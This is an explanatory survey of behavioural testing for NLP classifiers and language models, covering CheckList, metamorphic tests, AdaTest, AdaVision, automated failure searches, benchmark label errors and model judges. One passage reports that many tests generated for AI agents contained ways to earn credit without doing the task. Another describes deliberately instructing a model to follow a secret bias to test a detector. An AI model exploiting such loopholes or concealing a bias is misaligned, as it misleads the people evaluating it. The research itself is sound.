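Invariance and directional tests don't require the tester to know the true label. Suppose a classifier labels a message "positive" when it mentions Cuba and "negative" when Cuba is replaced with Canada. If the country makes no difference to the true label, at least one of the two answers is wrong. The tester can therefore repeat the test on any number of unlabelled messages. Directional tests also compare two outputs.

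These tests miss errors when a classifier is consistently wrong. To measure how often this happens, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests of this kind on three language models, using texts with known true labels. The model's answer to the original text was wrong in about 37% of the tests, but in only about 10% of the tests was it wrong and also inconsistent with the answer to the altered text. The tests therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong original answers. The error rate is high partly because one task often had several right answers and the researchers accepted only one. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the test failed, probably because the model got the altered text wrong. Checking the original labels alone would have missed those failures.

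### Results from 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. Google's service failed 76.4% of the cases in one negation test, built from the template above. Its sentiment score also rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases when they added a clearly negative phrase to messages. All three services failed at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

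They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two research models that are small by 2026 standards. One task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. On the standard benchmark, both models were right about 91% of the time, which is better than people do. On some simple templates, they failed most of the cases:

| Pair of questions | Right answer | BERT's failures | RoBERTa's failures |
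|---|---|---|---|
| How can I become more optimistic? / less pessimistic? | Same | 69.4% | 100% |
| Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm? / before 10pm? | Different | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| Does Anna love Benjamin? / Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | Same | 65.8% | 98.6% |
| Does Danielle support Alyssa? / Is Danielle supported by Alyssa? | Different | 97.4% | 100% |

RoBERTa failed almost every case in both of the last two rows. Always giving the same answer can't explain this, because a model that answered "same" to every pair of similar-looking questions would fail the last test but pass the one above it.

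### Does the method help testers?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried CheckList with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment service, which had already been through many rounds of testing and customer reports. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to run about 20. They found many bugs they hadn't known about. Some of their tests were also new to the researchers, such as whether the service could interpret the hashtag "#IHateYou". But there was no comparison group, and the researchers helped with the programming. The team may have found some of the bugs because they spent five hours testing, rather than because they used CheckList's grid of capabilities and test types.

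The second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people, eight from industry and ten from universities, each had two hours to test BERT on the Quora task. Six worked unaided, six received the list of capabilities, and six received both the list and the template tools. All wrote only minimum functionality tests. They rated the severity of each test's failures, and a rating of at least 3 out of 5 counted as a bug.

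| Average per person | Unaided | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People given the list and templates wrote more than twice as many tests as the unaided group and found almost three times as many bugs. Most of the improvement came with the list alone, which suggests that the main difficulty is thinking of what to test. With only six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 bugs with the list alone and 6.2 with the list and templates could easily be due to chance.

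The participants rated their own discoveries, though a new person who rated the same bugs gave nearly identical overall totals. A more serious limitation is that the study counts every test with bad results as a bug, even when two tests expose the same weakness. It therefore doesn't show that the third group found almost three times as many separate weaknesses.

### How to read a failure rate

Google's service failed 76.4% of the negated test sentences, but that rate may not match its failure rate on customers' negated sentences, because the tester chose the sentence frame and customers may seldom use it. The difference can be large. BERT failed 84.8% of the sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", yet it was right on 91.5% of real film-review sentences that contained a negation.

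A template's wording also limits how far the result extends. RoBERTa confused "before" and "after" in 34.4% of the pairs about eating late, but in none of the pairs about someone's life before or after "becoming an agent". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), language models' accuracy differed greatly between negations written as a prefix and the same negations written with "not".

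A thousand cases from one template are therefore much weaker evidence about negation than a thousand unrelated sentences. If m cases come from each template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent cases that n cases are worth:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 templates, 50 cases from each and a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 results are worth only about 196 independent ones.

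Ignoring the link between versions of the same problem can change a study's conclusion. GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark, uses templates to produce 50 new versions of each of 100 school problems. The paper introducing it reported that 25 language models did consistently worse on the new versions than on the originals, and took this as evidence that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and accounted for the link between versions. Only eight then showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the original benchmark, and accounting for that removed half of the remaining results.

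The choice of words to fill the gaps can matter even more. In *LoNLI*, Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021) tested whether BERT recognised contradictions such as the one between "John, but not Peter, is a doctor" and "Peter is a doctor". With men's names, it was right 92% of the time for professors, 80% for doctors and never for engineers or poets. A tester who used only engineers and poets would report a failure rate of 100%, while one who used only doctors and professors would report 14%.

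Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar split in a reading test. On sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", a version of BERT wrongly named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it was wrong 3.2% of the time. An equal mix of the two would give a failure rate of 46%, far from the rate for either group.

Low failure rates should be interpreted with the same care. The commercial services correctly labelled every sentence like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

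CheckList's failure rates also ignore confidence. In a minimum functionality test, a wrong label scored at 0.51 counts the same as one scored at 0.99. To find high-confidence errors, the tester has to keep the score for each case and count only the failures above a threshold. If 764 of 1,000 cases fail and 300 of those have scores above 0.9, the high-confidence failure rate at that threshold is 30%.

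Invariance tests can also find high-confidence errors without true labels. If the classifier gives different labels to two versions of an input, both with scores above 0.9, at least one label is a high-confidence error. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.6, a person has to check which label is wrong.

One set of CheckList results does show how confident the models were in their errors. BERT and RoBERTa had learned sentiment from examples labelled only positive or negative, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", each time giving either "positive" or "negative" a probability of at least two thirds. These are all high-confidence errors by the 0.65 threshold of the early searches. However, a model trained without a neutral label had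 little chance of passing.

### Recent language models

Newer models do well on many such tests and badly on a few. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) made CheckList-style changes to 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions, then gave them to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models passed between 60% and 98% of the cases, depending on the test and the prompt. They passed least often on questions with an added negation.

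Some of these failures may be due to flawed tests. One negation example changes "common" to "not uncommon", which means nearly the same thing, but the stated rule requires the opposite answer. Another example marks GPT-4o as failing because it called "I'm really hungry" neutral and "I'm really starving" negative, a distinction many people would make.

Automatic alterations have the same problem on a larger scale. In the 560,000 tests by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4 failed 14% and the three models together failed 18%, and the rates ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the kind of alteration. But when the researchers checked more than 900 of the failures by hand, only 62% were real faults. In one case, the program had misspelled "capital" as "apitpul". *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the alteration and the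 task. Language models can also answer the same input differently each time. Of the tests that failed at first, only 28% failed in all ten runs.

For hate speech, the tests show whether a model tends to miss hateful posts or flag harmless ones. HateCheck, a suite of such tests, has separate sets of hateful and harmless posts. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 wrongly flagged 93.75% of the harmless posts that quote hate speech to oppose it. Its highest error rate on any type of hateful post was 7.78%. An advertiser worried about hateful pages that pass as benign might accept that many false alarms in exchange for so few misses. Mistral, another language model, would suit that advertiser less well because it missed 39% of the posts containing slurs.

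*SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends these tests to Southeast Asian languages. In Vietnamese, nine fine-tuned models recognised nearly all types of hateful post at least 90% of the time, but they correctly classified only 25% to 63% of harmless posts with swear words. Every score on the swearing test is a multiple of one eighth, so the test probably had only eight cases, and a single answer would change a model's score by 12.5 percentage points.

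In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, the largest recent test of negation, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) also examined confidence. They asked eight language models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the first question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the second. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%, and the range for all eight models was 37% to 71%. People rarely ask such questions, so these aren't error rates in ordinary use.

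The six open models repeated their first answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to the way the models handle "not". The word weakens the original answer and strengthens a favourite alternative, such as "Paris", but a model can still give the original answer if that answer was strong enough to begin with. They measured confidence in the correct answer to the first question. To count high-confidence errors, a tester would also need the model's confidence when it wrongly repeated "Madrid".

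## How much of the test writing can a language model do?

With CheckList, testers still had to think of every sentence frame themselves. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents AdaTest, a tool that leaves most of the writing to GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The tester mainly judges and sorts what GPT-3 writes.

A tester begins with a topic, such as neutral statements about identity, and a few example tests. Each test pairs an input with a requirement, for instance that the classifier must not label "I am a racial minority" negative. It also has a failure score, which can be the classifier's confidence in the forbidden label. Each round has four steps:

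1. AdaTest picks about seven tests from the topic, favouring variety and high failure scores, and puts them in a prompt.
2. GPT-3 writes similar tests, typically 25 to 150 of them.
3. AdaTest runs these through the classifier and sorts them by failure score.
4. The tester reads the top few, accepts the valid ones, rejects the rest and may group some into a subtopic.

The accepted tests go into the next prompt, so the suggestions move towards failure even if the classifier passed every test at the start. In one session on negative sentences, the classifier gave "This is not good" a 0 probability of being positive. The tester then accepted "I didn't think the pizza was any good", which scored 0.28, a similar sentence about Thai escargot, which scored 0.6, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which scored 0.94. The last is a high-confidence error even by the stricter threshold of 0.9.

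Each suggestion gets an expected label from its topic, so the classifier's score is a useful guide to errors here, unlike in a pool of unlabelled inputs. If every sentence in a topic should be negative, a confident "positive" is probably an error. The tester still has to check the expected label. For example, GPT-3 suggested "I am tired of being silenced" as a sentence that the classifier should not call negative. The sentence is negative, so the tester should reject it.

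### Failures found per minute

Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with a background in machine learning to test Microsoft's sentiment service and GPT-2, an older language model used here to complete sentences. Each task lasted eight minutes and came with a topic and four tests that the model passed. The participants used AdaTest for some tasks and CheckList for others, and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) gives the rates as 0.6 to 2 failures per minute for AdaTest and 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList.

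The count reasonably left out invalid tests and near-duplicates, but excluding near-duplicates may have put CheckList at a disadvantage, since a template produces hundreds of them. The failures are more informative than the count. In the original CheckList study, the sentiment service failed at most 4% of test cases on the same topics, yet the participants found many failures on those topics. For example, the service correctly labelled "I really liked this place" positive but labelled "I really like this place" neutral.

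In a second study, 24 people with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative, tested Perspective API, a commercial classifier of toxic comments. They looked for acceptable political statements that it classified as toxic. For each of two topics, left-wing and right-wing opinions, they spent five minutes writing their own statements and seeing the classifier's output instantly, then ten minutes using AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Since AdaTest always came second, practice may explain part of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would leave at least a fourfold gain.

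Six more people then judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for their own political side. They approved statements by testers who shared their views twice as often as statements by testers who were playing a role. AdaTest can supply many sentences, but a tester from outside a group may still misjudge what the group considers acceptable.

### Repairing the classifier and testing it again

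AdaTest also has an outer loop, in which the developer fine-tunes the classifier (trains it further) on the failures and then tests it again. Retesting matters because the first round of fine-tuning often overcorrects. One classifier had labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative, and after fine-tuning it labelled almost every statement about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". Another round of testing exposed this shortcut, and fine-tuning on the new failures removed it.

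Ribeiro and Lundberg measured the effect on two RoBERTa-based classifiers, one for sentiment and one for duplicate questions on Quora. For each, they chose six topics with high failure rates and compared two sources of repair data, 50 examples per topic from CheckList's templates and the tests produced with AdaTest. They started AdaTest with five examples and ran it until failures became hard to find, which took three to four rounds on average and gave about 42 tests per topic for duplicate questions and 56 for sentiment. They mixed the repair data with an equal amount of the original training data so that the classifier would not forget its task.

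To check for new faults, they ran the repaired classifiers on the published CheckList suites (53 topics for questions and 39 for sentiment). A topic counted as broken if its error rate rose past 20%, and as fixed if the rate fell below 20%. In the vast majority of cases, AdaTest's data fixed the chosen topics and several others without breaking any. The template data often broke other topics. So did data from AdaTest's first round alone, which suggests that much of the protection comes from retesting. Training on thousands of question pairs altered by another program, Polyjuice, fixed two topics and broke one, while training on about 250 AdaTest tests fixed 11 and broke none.

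They also measured accuracy after repairs on all six topics:

| Test data | Before repair | Template repair | AdaTest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ordinary | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Questions, harder set from another source | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, harder set from another source | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

So AdaTest's repairs helped on unfamiliar data and did little harm on ordinary data. But the check for broken topics is coarse. A topic whose error rate rose from 2% to 18% would not count as broken, and a fault outside the suite's topics would not show up at all. For example, one repair led the classifier to treat questions about becoming "more British" and "less American" as duplicates. AdaTest found this fault, but no topic in the suite covered it. Ribeiro and Lundberg accept that other new bugs may have gone unnoticed,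 and Microsoft, where both worked, says the loop cannot guarantee that no shortcut remains.

Microsoft also reports a trial with a team that had spent three months on a classifier for spotting tasks in meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList for testing and GPT-3 to write extra training data. Four hours with AdaTest raised the classifier's F1 score on new data from 0.66 to 0.77. Since the team had already been using the same language model, the improvement probably came from the cycle of testing and repair.

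### Letting the tester ask for particular tests

An AdaTest user influences GPT-3 mainly through the tests they have already accepted. Rastogi and colleagues built AdaTest++ so that the user can also write a request, such as "Write sentences about friendship". It shows all topics as a tree, with the number of passed and failed tests in each, and lets the user mark a result "Not sure".

Rastogi and colleagues then watched six researchers who study algorithmic harms use an early version. They drew on known weaknesses of language models and also formed hypotheses from the failures they saw. One researcher noticed that the classifier had labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" positive, and suspected that it would misread any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. The team turned such strategies into five fill-in prompts for less experienced testers.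 Testers can use one of these prompts to request sentences that follow a given pattern, which makes a hypothesis like this easy to test.

Six employees of a technology company tried the finished tool for 30 minutes each. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment service for bias about identity, and three tested a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. They found about 0.8 failures a minute, which is within the range for AdaTest. The AdaTest testers had an easier job, though, because they had a narrow topic and some tests to start from. The failures covered 26 topics. For example, the sentiment service labelled "He was born into a poor family" negative, and the bot made up restaurants in Seattle. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show which of the changes helped.

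Some testers looked only for evidence that supported their hypothesis. Two who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic didn't save the sums it got right. Another asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but not for unbiased sentences about Mormons, which would have shown whether mentioning the group was enough to change the label. A language model that writes examples on request can make this worse by quickly supplying many tests that fit the tester's theory.

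### The same method with photographs

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, which finds images instead of writing sentences. The tester types a description, such as "stop sign", and the program retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The tester marks a few results as passes, failures or off-topic. The next search combines the description with up to three of the marked pictures, preferably failures, so the results move towards pictures that the tested model gets wrong. GPT-3 suggests new descriptions.

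Forty people with graduate training in machine learning tested an image classifier, Google's object detector or a captioning program. Each did one round with AdaVision and one with a version that did not adapt to earlier failures. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve people found at least two separate bugs with it, compared with one person using the simpler version. They discovered, for example, that the detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow.

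Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino, the error-grouping algorithm whose groups had helped students write correct descriptions. This time a program wrote the descriptions. Depending on the program, 33% or 62% of them were nonsensical or didn't mention the object. The rest were coherent but didn't identify weak spots. The classifier failed on 7% to 9% of new pictures that matched them, compared with 28% for AdaVision's descriptions. Human judgement therefore seems to matter a good deal in turning a set of errors into a description.

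Fine-tuning the classifier on 600 pictures from AdaVision's topics raised its accuracy on new pictures of the same kinds from 72.6% to 91.2%. Accuracy did not fall on 19 control topics, which Gao and colleagues chose to reveal whether the classifier had learned shortcuts. For instance, it had often mistaken lemons beside tea for consommé, so they checked that it could still recognise consommé. Fine-tuning on 600 generic pictures of the same objects instead raised accuracy to 82.5%, so about half of the improvement did not depend on finding failures first.

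### Searches with fewer people

Newer systems remove people from more of the process, so the correct answers have to come from somewhere else. In *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes whole templates with their labels, and five small classifiers vote on each test case. If at most half of them agree with the label, another language model rewrites the case. Small classifiers failed 31% of the final sentiment tests and 35% of the final text similarity tests, compared with 16% and 18% for CheckList. But the system discards every case that all five voters get right, which raises the failure rate without finding any new errors. And if most of the voters share a mistake, they can vote against a correct label.

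ProbeLLM, the search by Huang and colleagues that rewards both the number and variety of errors, uses only questions with checkable answers. The model that writes the questions can run Python code or search the web to establish the answers. Llama 3.1 8B got 71% to 90% of these questions wrong, depending on the subject, compared with 35% to 67% of the questions from two earlier automated methods. Each test cost less than 10 cents. This approach leaves out tasks such as judging hate speech, where neither code nor a web search can settle the answer.

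*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the most recent system, extends the method to AI agents. A model builds a working environment, a task, a sample solution and a program that checks the result. Across 22 combinations of language model and agent software, the system collected 1,244 failures and described 536 types. Two human annotators accepted 90% of the descriptions in a sample of 30 and rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones.

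Many of the generated tests were faulty, though. Automatic checks rejected 349 of 1,451 attempts, and a second model that reviewed the rest rejected another 638. The most common fault was a way to earn credit without doing the task.

ProbeAgent also tests its own explanations of failures by building new tasks that should cause the same error. It could run at least three such tasks for 94 of the explanations. The error recurred in at least two thirds of the tasks for only 20 of these explanations, and it never recurred for 48. A language model's explanation of a single failure is therefore a poor guide to how the agent will behave on other tasks, much like the untested descriptions that people wrote of error groups.

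*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, like CheckList's invariance tests, doesn't require correct answers. A language model reads 30 job, loan or university applications and proposes features that might influence a decision. The system then adds or removes each feature in hundreds or thousands of applications and checks whether the tested model's decisions change consistently. It reports only features that the tested model rarely cites as a reason. In tests of seven models, it found known biases related to gender and race, and new ones, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications. The effects were small, about two to six percentage points.

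People still have to decide which findings are a problem. Arcuschin and colleagues leave this to the user, because an unstated factor may be legitimate. A lender might have a good reason to consider some feature of an application, but a statistical test cannot establish whether the lender should. Deciding which label is correct can be just as difficult. AdaTest++ users were unsure whether "She is a single mother who is working to support her children" is positive or neutral, and the classifier's developers would have to settle that before anyone could call either label an error.

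### Does the language model have the same blind spots?

A language model might fail to suggest the inputs that another language model handles badly. Rastogi and colleagues expected AdaTest's suggestions to lack diversity, since text from language models doesn't reflect the full variety of the world. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their system tests only the biases that the language model proposes. Each round of the loop also imitates earlier failures, so a tester may keep finding the same kind of error, as the bandit search did with white chihuahuas.

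The evidence for shared gaps is mixed. Xing and colleagues gave four language models sentiment tests built from templates written by people or by a language model. The models failed 35% of the tests from human templates and 20% of those from machine-written ones. Small, older classifiers failed about 32% of each kind. We would expect this pattern if language models shared weaknesses with each other but not with the older classifiers. On text similarity, however, the language models failed slightly more of the tests from machine-written templates, an average of 38% compared with 34%.

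The AdaTest++ study provides contrary evidence. GPT-3 suggested tests for a bot that also ran on GPT-3. The testers found about 20 failures each, and nearly two thirds came from tests that GPT-3 had written. A model can evidently write questions that it cannot answer correctly. But people identified the wrong answers, and GPT-3 might have labelled many of them correct.

Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) studied this recognition task on errors in chatbot conversations in *Towards Automated Error Discovery*. When they treated a quarter of the error types as unknown, leaving them out of the model's instructions, GPT-4o identified 33% of the known types in one dataset and none of the unknown ones. When three quarters were unknown, it identified 19% of the known types in that dataset and 31% of the unknown ones. It also did better on the unknown types in two other datasets, by 17 and 2 percentage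 points. The model was therefore often unreliable, but not always worse on unknown types.

People working alone also have a narrow range. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked a bilingual speaker to look for gender mistakes in translations from English to Portuguese. Without help, the speaker combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about family members and jobs, and found four mistakes. With AdaTest, the same person found 32, involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates.

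A more direct check is to plant errors and see whether the system finds them. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to follow a secret bias in 40 test cases, and their system detected 34 of them. It missed the other six because a filter wrongly marked the bias as mentioned in the model's reasoning. But the researchers had to think of each bias before they could plant it, so the test gives little evidence about whether the system can find biases that neither people nor language models would think to look for.

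## When a person and the classifier disagree, which is wrong?

The searches described so far usually record an error when the oracle's label differs from the classifier's. But the oracle can be wrong too, and its mistakes matter most when the classifier's are rare. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 confident predictions and 5 are wrong. An annotator checks them all, spots the 5 errors and wrongly disputes 2% of the 995 correct predictions. Of the roughly 25 predictions the annotator flags as errors, about 20 are correct.

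The same annotator would look much better with a worse classifier. If 200 of the 1,000 predictions were wrong, only 16 of the 216 flags would be false. In general, if a share e of the predictions are wrong, and the annotator contradicts a share s of the wrong ones and a share f of the correct ones, then

share of flags that are real errors = e × s / (e × s + (1 − e) × f)

False flags can also make a well-calibrated classifier look overconfident. Such a classifier gets about one in 100 predictions wrong at a score of 0.99, but this annotator would flag about three as wrong. The ratio of errors found to errors predicted would be about 3 instead of 1.

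### What a second opinion costs

"Beat the Machine" relied on trained judges, but a second person can also check the flags. If that person works independently and has the same 2% error rate, they will wrongly uphold an average of 0.4 of the 20 false flags. This takes only 25 extra labels.

Checking the flags does nothing about errors that the first reviewer overlooked. The next table assumes that each reviewer also misses one in five real errors:

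| Procedure | Labels needed | Real errors found (out of 5) | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks everything | 1,000 | 4.0 | 19.9 |
| A second reviewer checks the flags, and both must agree | 1,024 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Two reviewers check everything, and a third settles disagreements | 2,041 | 4.5 | 1.2 |

These figures depend on the reviewers' mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that the 20 false flags come from 40 ambiguous inputs, and that any reviewer has a 50% chance of contradicting the classifier on each one. The first reviewer still contradicts 2% of the correct predictions, but the second now upholds about 10 of the 20 false flags.

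A reviewer may disagree with the classifier because the reviewer made a simple mistake, because competent people disagree about the input, or because the model has information the reviewer lacks. Repeating the review works well only for simple mistakes.

### Mistakes in standard test sets

Researchers usually treat the labels in a test set as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked the labels in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They used a model's predictions to estimate how many labels in each dataset were wrong, then flagged that many examples, starting with those where the model scored another label furthest above the given one.

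Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where only a random sample of the flagged examples was checked. Each worker said whether the example showed the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three workers chose the given label alone, that label counted as an error.

By this standard, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, with rates from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of drawings. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes, nearly 6% of the labels checked in this way were wrong (2,916 of 50,000). On average, only 51% of the flags were right. Most flags were false in the two cleanest collections, as expected from the arithmetic, with 85 of 100 false for the digits and 221 of 275 for a set of small photos.

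The flags also missed most of ImageNet's label errors. When experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimate for the whole set to about 20%. In more than half of these cases, the given label was right but another label also fit.

The experts spent 67 seconds on each label, and the workers spent 5. At those speeds, five workers could check all 5,440 ImageNet flags in about 38 hours of combined labour, while two experts would need about 1,860 hours for all 50,000 images.

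Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, have since had seven trained annotators relabel the whole set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had more than one valid label, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier reviews, partly because the annotators at first labelled every object they could find, even a tiny sock near a fountain. Volkov and colleagues dropped this rule because the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

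Correcting the labels raised the measured accuracy of some models much more than others. On images with at least one valid label, GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 91%. A likely explanation is that classifiers trained on ImageNet learn to repeat its systematic mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on the mislabelled images alone, and the model that came first by the original labels was 29th by the corrected ones. If a classifier repeats the mistake in a label, there is no disagreement to investigate, and the error is not counted.

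*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled a test of whether models report objects that are not in a photo. Some parts of the test had more label errors than others, and correcting the errors noticeably changed the ranking of models.

### Which errors remain after the labels are corrected?

When models reach about 95% on a test, researchers often attribute the remaining errors to bad labels. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this for 15 older tests. They gave questions from each test to several language models and read every question that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One contradictory school maths problem begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty.

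They then counted the errors that remained for two dozen models. These are the results for three of the tests:

| Test | Original questions | Removed | Relabelled | Average errors per model, before | Average errors per model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple maths) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

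Most of the apparent errors on SVAMP came from bad questions, while nearly all of those on the pronoun test were real. Cleaning the benchmarks also revealed patterns in the models' real errors. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, correctly calculated that a school trip needed 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made the same mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

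This procedure takes little work because people read only the disputed questions, but it misses any question where all the models agree with a wrong answer. Reviewers can also make new mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their questions with an earlier expert revision and found one difference, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The same project later revised the full GSM8K test set, according to *SWI* (2025). *KisMATH* (2025) used disagreements with a single model, OpenAI's o3, to find 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 GSM8K questions. That is 2%, compared with 9% in the sample of 300. Using more models flags more questions for review, and the two teams may also have judged ambiguity differently.

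Annotation errors can be much more common in specialised tests. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports them in about 42% of the items checked in two datasets for translating sentences into formal logic. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of language models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

### When competent people differ

Some inputs have no label that all competent people would accept. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model picks the dictionary sense of a word in context. The best models now score about 95%, so mistakes in the answer key can decide their ranking. A panel of models selected suspicious items, three lexicographers reviewed each independently, and a fixed two-out-of-three rule decided the result. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items.

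Even these professionals often disagreed on the hard items. Their agreement was 0.537 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy rose. Some of the models' apparent errors therefore seem to depend on distinctions that experts don't make reliably.

Adding reviewers is an expensive way to settle cases where competent people disagree about the label. If 60% of them would choose one of two labels, a panel of three will choose it 65% of the time and a panel of five 68% of the time, so another panel could easily reverse the decision. By comparison, if three reviewers each make independent mistakes 2% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

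It makes more sense to report disputed inputs separately, as Parrish and colleagues did when they left 38.5% of the CATS4ML pairs out of their error counts. Otherwise the number of high-confidence errors depends partly on who was on the panel. The classifier's score on a disputed input may still be a problem, though. If people split 60 to 40 over the label, a score of 0.99 for either label doesn't reflect their disagreement.

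### When the model knows more than the annotator

Few people can tell a mink from a polecat in a photo. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared the original labels and GPT-4o's answers with an expert's labels for 159 ImageNet photos of the weasel family. The original labels matched the expert's for 70% of the photos, and GPT-4o's answers did for 84%. Using the expert's labels instead of the originals reduced GPT-4o's error count from 57 to 25. Its advantage did not extend to every species, since it recognised only 18% of the polecats.

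Adding reviewers who lack this knowledge would not fix the count. They might all reject the same correct answer, and their agreement would make the false error look well confirmed. They could also accept a wrong answer because they can't see why it is wrong. Settling such a case takes an expert or evidence from outside the image. Volkov and colleagues corrected the label "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

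Trained people also make mistakes with more ordinary objects. Kisel and colleagues asked their annotators to recheck images where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, showing them the competing labels without saying which came from a model. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own, so neither the person's original label nor the model's could be assumed correct.

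Volkov and colleagues conclude that trained people who can see a model's suggestions do better than either people or models alone. They also warn that the suggestions may influence the annotators, even when nobody knows where the suggestions came from.

### Using a language model as the oracle

A language model can check far more inputs than people can, but it may make the same mistakes as the classifier. People's slips mostly add correct predictions to a short list of real errors, whereas a model that shares the classifier's mistakes leaves real errors off the list.

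In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges also overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

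With only two possible labels, a judge and a classifier that are both wrong about an input give it the same label, so their disagreements don't reveal the error. If the judge mislabels three of the five inputs the classifier gets wrong, it will miss those three errors even if it is right about every other input. A second judge will find them only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that combining different kinds of judge may not help much. It compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one judge to another brought little improvement. However, the study defined errors by human raters' labels, so some of the shared "errors" may reflect disagreement among the raters or conventions that nobody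 had explained to the models.

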